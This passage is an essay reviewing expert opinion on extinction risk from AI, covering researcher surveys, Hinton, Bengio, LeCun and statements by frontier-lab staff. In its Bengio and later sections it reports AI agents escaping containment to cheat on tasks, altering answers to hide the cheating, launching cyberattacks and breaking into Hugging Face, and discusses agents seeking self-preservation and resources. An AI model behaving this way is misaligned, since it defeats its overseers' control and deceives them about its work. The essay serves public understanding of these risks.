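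Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher in Amsterdam, took part in the 2023 survey and later regretted it. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* quotes him as saying that the survey encouraged "baseless speculation about human extinction" without specifying a mechanism. He is right that people who imagine different mechanisms are not answering quite the same question. But the 2022 answers suggest that naming a mechanism might have raised the figure.

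In the same article, the computer scientist Thomas Dietterich objected that some questions assumed people would eventually build machines able to do every possible task, an assumption not every researcher accepts. His objection applies to the question about five outcomes, but not to the direct question about extinction, because a researcher who thinks such machines are impossible can answer zero.

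A University College London survey asked over 4,000 researchers in more than 90 countries "What worries you most about AI?" instead of asking for probabilities, according to Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* Intelligibberish's *Only 3% of AI Researchers Worry About the Apocalypse* (2026) reports that only 3 per cent raised existential risk. The article argues that asking for the probability of extinction steers people towards extreme outcomes, whereas people who choose their own worries mention misinformation, job losses and surveillance.

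The article's title overstates the finding, because the survey asked what worried people *most*. A researcher who thinks misinformation is certain and extinction 5 per cent likely may well name misinformation. The two surveys are therefore compatible. Many researchers see a risk of extinction when asked about it, but few name it as their main worry. Tech Brew (2025) quotes the UCL team's complaint that the wide range of researchers' views is "currently drowned out by the loud voices of a few powerful people".

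### Who did not answer

About 15 per cent of the people Grace and her colleagues invited in 2023 took part, which implies roughly 18,500 invitations. If 45 per cent of respondents gave at least a 10 per cent chance to an outcome as bad as extinction, they were about 7 per cent of everybody invited. Nobody knows what the rest thought. They may have been just as worried but too busy to answer, or they may have considered the subject silly.

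In AI Impacts' *FAQ*, Grace defends her survey by comparing it with UCL's, which was 53 per cent larger but had a response rate of only 4 per cent. She adds that the UCL team did not make clear how it chose whom to invite, and apparently excluded a fifth of the completed answers. Grace has an interest in defending her own survey, but a higher response rate does reduce the risk of bias.

A group of interested people can be very unrepresentative. Before a public event at Harvard on the existential risk from AI, the organisers asked the audience a slightly altered version of the direct question, and the mean answer was 50.5 per cent. Self-selection does not explain the whole difference from Grace's results, because the audience were not AI researchers and AI had progressed rapidly in the two years since her survey. But if worried people were even slightly more likely to answer her survey, her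 figures are too high.

Experts also differ in how well they know the arguments. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) reports a survey of 111 AI experts, of whom 78 per cent agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. Only 21 per cent had heard of "instrumental convergence", the idea that machines with very different goals would have similar reasons to stay switched on and acquire resources. The least worried experts were the least familiar with such ideas.

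People who know the arguments may be more worried because the arguments persuaded them, or because only people who are already worried read about the subject. The survey collected answers only once and did not follow people as they learned more, so it cannot show which explanation is right. It does show that most of the experts who accepted or rejected the worry had never come across one of its central arguments under its usual name.

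### Hinton and Bengio

Hinton's estimate of the risk varies with the source. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) lists him at 50 per cent, while JLW Newsletter (2026) puts him at 10 to 20 per cent. Hinton has said that the higher figure is his own view and that he lowers it out of respect for colleagues who disagree. This is reasonable, but averaging the lower figure with those colleagues' estimates counts their opinions twice.

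Hinton's main reason, which he gave in interviews in 2023, is that digital minds can share what they learn. Thousands of copies of one model can each learn something different and pass it to all the others at once. Turing expected machines to sharpen their wits by talking to one another, but copying is far faster than conversation, and people can't share knowledge that way. Hinton also expects a machine with almost any goal to recognize that more control would help it achieve that goal.

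Bengio became worried at about the same time. Fortune (2023) lists him among more than 1,000 experts who signed an open letter in March 2023 calling for a six-month pause in advanced AI research. Two months later, leading researchers and the heads of the largest AI companies signed a one-sentence statement saying that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. It gave no probability, so people who disagreed about the size of the risk could all sign it.

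In his appeal of 8 October 2026, *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*, Bengio explains that he was slow to take the danger seriously because he "fell into the trap of motivated reasoning". He could not face the thought that his life's work might do harm, so he told himself that the danger was remote and that others would find a solution in time. ChatGPT convinced him that researchers were much further along than he had assumed and still did not know how to control what they were building.

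Bengio says he played down the danger for his own benefit, whereas critics often accuse researchers of exaggerating it for theirs. His change of mind is somewhat more impressive because he had to give up a comfortable belief, but that does not show that his new belief is right.

Yoshua Bengio's argument starts from how neural networks are made. In an interview excerpted in CEOInterviews' *Yoshua Bengio on AI safety*, he says that nobody decides what a network will do in each circumstance. Its makers give it experience, "and then you get what you get." He thinks the danger is greatest in agents, AI systems that pursue goals by taking actions on their own. Bengio (2025), in *AI Catastrophic Risks & Scientist AI Solution*, warns of agents that deceive people and try to preserve themselves, and proposes building AI that is designed to understand the world but has no goals. People could then use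 it to check what agents do.

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), which Bengio wrote with colleagues, argues that an unlikely event can be just as worrying as a likely one if it is bad enough. His case therefore doesn't require loss of control to be likely. The argument is sound, but a government can't use it alone to decide how much to give up to avoid a risk that one expert puts at 20 per cent and another at almost nothing.

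By 2026 Bengio could also cite incidents. In his September speech, *Professor Yoshua Bengio's speech at the UN Security Council*, he described agents that had escaped containment to cheat on their assigned tasks, launched coordinated cyberattacks and altered their answers to hide the cheating. The Korea Times' *'We're losing control,' says AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio* (2026) reports his call for guardrails like those on nuclear weapons. In October he and Geoffrey Hinton signed a letter calling for an international AI regulator and for companies to make such breaches public, according to *Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio join 400 scientists calling for international AI regulator* (Nichols, 2026).

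Bengio's October appeal asked staff who put safety first to leave the frontier companies. He admits that they have far more information and resources where they are. One objection is that the least cautious people will build the machines if the most cautious leave. Bengio answers that safety work at the companies does not slow the race enough, and sometimes gives way to making the next model easier to ship. He was also recruiting for LawZero, a nonprofit he had founded to build safe AI, and told his readers that it lacked time "and people like you".

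### LeCun and other sceptics

Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio and was formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, thinks an asteroid is more likely to wipe people out than AI is. JLW Newsletter gives his estimate of the risk from AI as less than 0.01 per cent and Bengio's as about 20 per cent, so the two differ by a factor of at least 2,000. Careful surveys cannot settle a disagreement that large between people who know the technology equally well, so one has to look at their reasons.

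LeCun and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador argued in 2019 that people confuse intelligence with the wish to dominate. In their view, humans have that wish because they evolved as social animals that competed for rank and survival, while machines did not evolve and will have only the drives that engineers give them. LeCun has also said that trying to make superintelligent machines safe now is like trying to make jet aircraft safe before anyone had invented the jet engine.

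The argument about evolution is a good reply to anyone who expects machines to resent people, but it is weak against instrumental convergence, which needs no drive to dominate, only a task that is easier to finish without interference. The agents that broke out to cheat on their tasks apparently did so because it helped them score well. These incidents show that a machine can evade its makers' restrictions without an evolved wish for power. LeCun can still argue that engineers will learn to prevent this, as they learned to prevent engine failures.

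The argument about jet engines depends on timing. *Will Humanity Be Rendered Obsolete by AI?* lists LeCun as the leading expert most sceptical of early dates, expecting artificial general intelligence around 2040 to 2050 or later. It gives Hinton's estimate as 2028 to 2030. If LeCun is right, people will have a long time to study successive designs and correct their faults.

### Staff inside the laboratories

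In July 2026, 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*. They warned of "a real risk" that automated AI research would accelerate progress beyond people's ability to understand or control the resulting systems. They asked the American government to support international work on tools for deliberately slowing frontier AI development, but did not ask it to slow anything yet. The list of signatures does not show how many of their colleagues read the statement and declined to sign.

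The September statements were blunter. When Coxon resigned from Anthropic, he wrote in a post that the people building AI "earnestly believe" it could kill everyone by the end of the decade (Zeteo, *The AI Apocalypse?*, 2026). Researchers had resigned with such warnings before, but this time important staff still at the company publicly agreed with him, as Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*.

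Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science (research on making AI systems do what people intend), was one of them. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) report in *AISN #81*, the Center for AI Safety's newsletter, that he personally put the chance of extinction within a decade above 10 per cent, although he judged current models to be low-risk. He also said that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for controlling superintelligence, according to The Rundown AI's *Anthropic exit raises doubts about its safety message*.

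Hubinger's estimate is higher than the conference authors' 5 per cent, and its narrower terms make it more alarming still. He meant that AI could kill everybody within ten years, whereas their question had no deadline and let them count disempowerment as well.

Others gave similar views:

- Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind put extinction at 10 per cent or more and called that "ridiculously high", as The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk* reports.
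- Samuel Marks of Anthropic said that AI developers believe their technology could cause extinction or something similarly bad, according to The Peak's *The AI apocalypse warnings are getting louder*.
- Paul Christiano, who helped invent a widely used method of training AI on people's preferences, saw a "meaningful risk" of irreversible loss of control "in the very near term", as Chivers (2026), in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning*, reports.

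These people volunteered their opinions in the same week, in response to the same post, and several work together, so their opinions are not independent. Colleagues who disagreed had much less reason to say anything. The statements show that serious worry is common enough among senior safety staff to be respectable, but not how common it is among everyone who builds the models.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has put the chance of something going "really quite catastrophically wrong" for civilisation at 10 to 25 per cent. People often list this figure beside Hubinger's, but Amodei included harm done by people, organisations and nations as well as by the model itself. He could hold that estimate while thinking extinction quite unlikely.

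### Which early arguments survive

Current researchers rely most on Wiener's argument. His example of a machine that wins a war game "on points" but loses the country closely resembles the agent that cheats to get a good score. Bengio's remark about giving a network experience also counters Samuel's claim that a machine produces only what people put into it. Samuel chose the features for his checkers program himself, but nobody chooses a large neural network's features that way.

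The idea of an intelligence explosion has also survived. It is now usually called recursive self-improvement, though one comment published with *Pacing the Frontier* still uses Good's phrase. Instrumental convergence explains why a machine would resist being switched off, which Good did not, and it has largely replaced Wiener's comparison with an intelligent slave.

These arguments are no longer about a machine in one building. Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, has described "self-sovereign" agents that earn money, buy their own computing power and spread across networks. After OpenAI agents escaped their intended environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, he warned that loss of control is "entirely possible", according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026). The agents Ball describes would need only customers, and would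 not have to persuade somebody to appoint the right operators, as Good's machine did.

Butler's claim that machines evolve by selection now plays little part in the debate, but his point about dependence has returned in work on gradual loss of control. The 1966 argument about rival nations has hardly changed. Axios quotes the Trump administration's view that America cannot pause because "the Chinese won't pause." Bengio rejects this, arguing that neither country is prepared to build such machines safely, much like McCarthy's reply in 1973. He also recalled that in 1946 the United States offered to put atomic weapons under international control, and that rivalry ended the plan within a year.

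Sceptics still make two of the early objections. LeCun's claim that machines have only the drives people give them is close to what Samuel and McCarthy argued. The survey of 111 experts found that the field is still divided mainly between people who see AI as a controllable tool and people who see it as an uncontrollable agent.

The other objection is that it is too early to act. McCarthy wanted to wait until people understood intelligence, and LeCun wants to wait until someone has a design for the machine. The employees who signed *Pacing the Frontier* want to prepare now because they think that their companies may be close to automating AI research and that nobody yet has the tools to slow it down.
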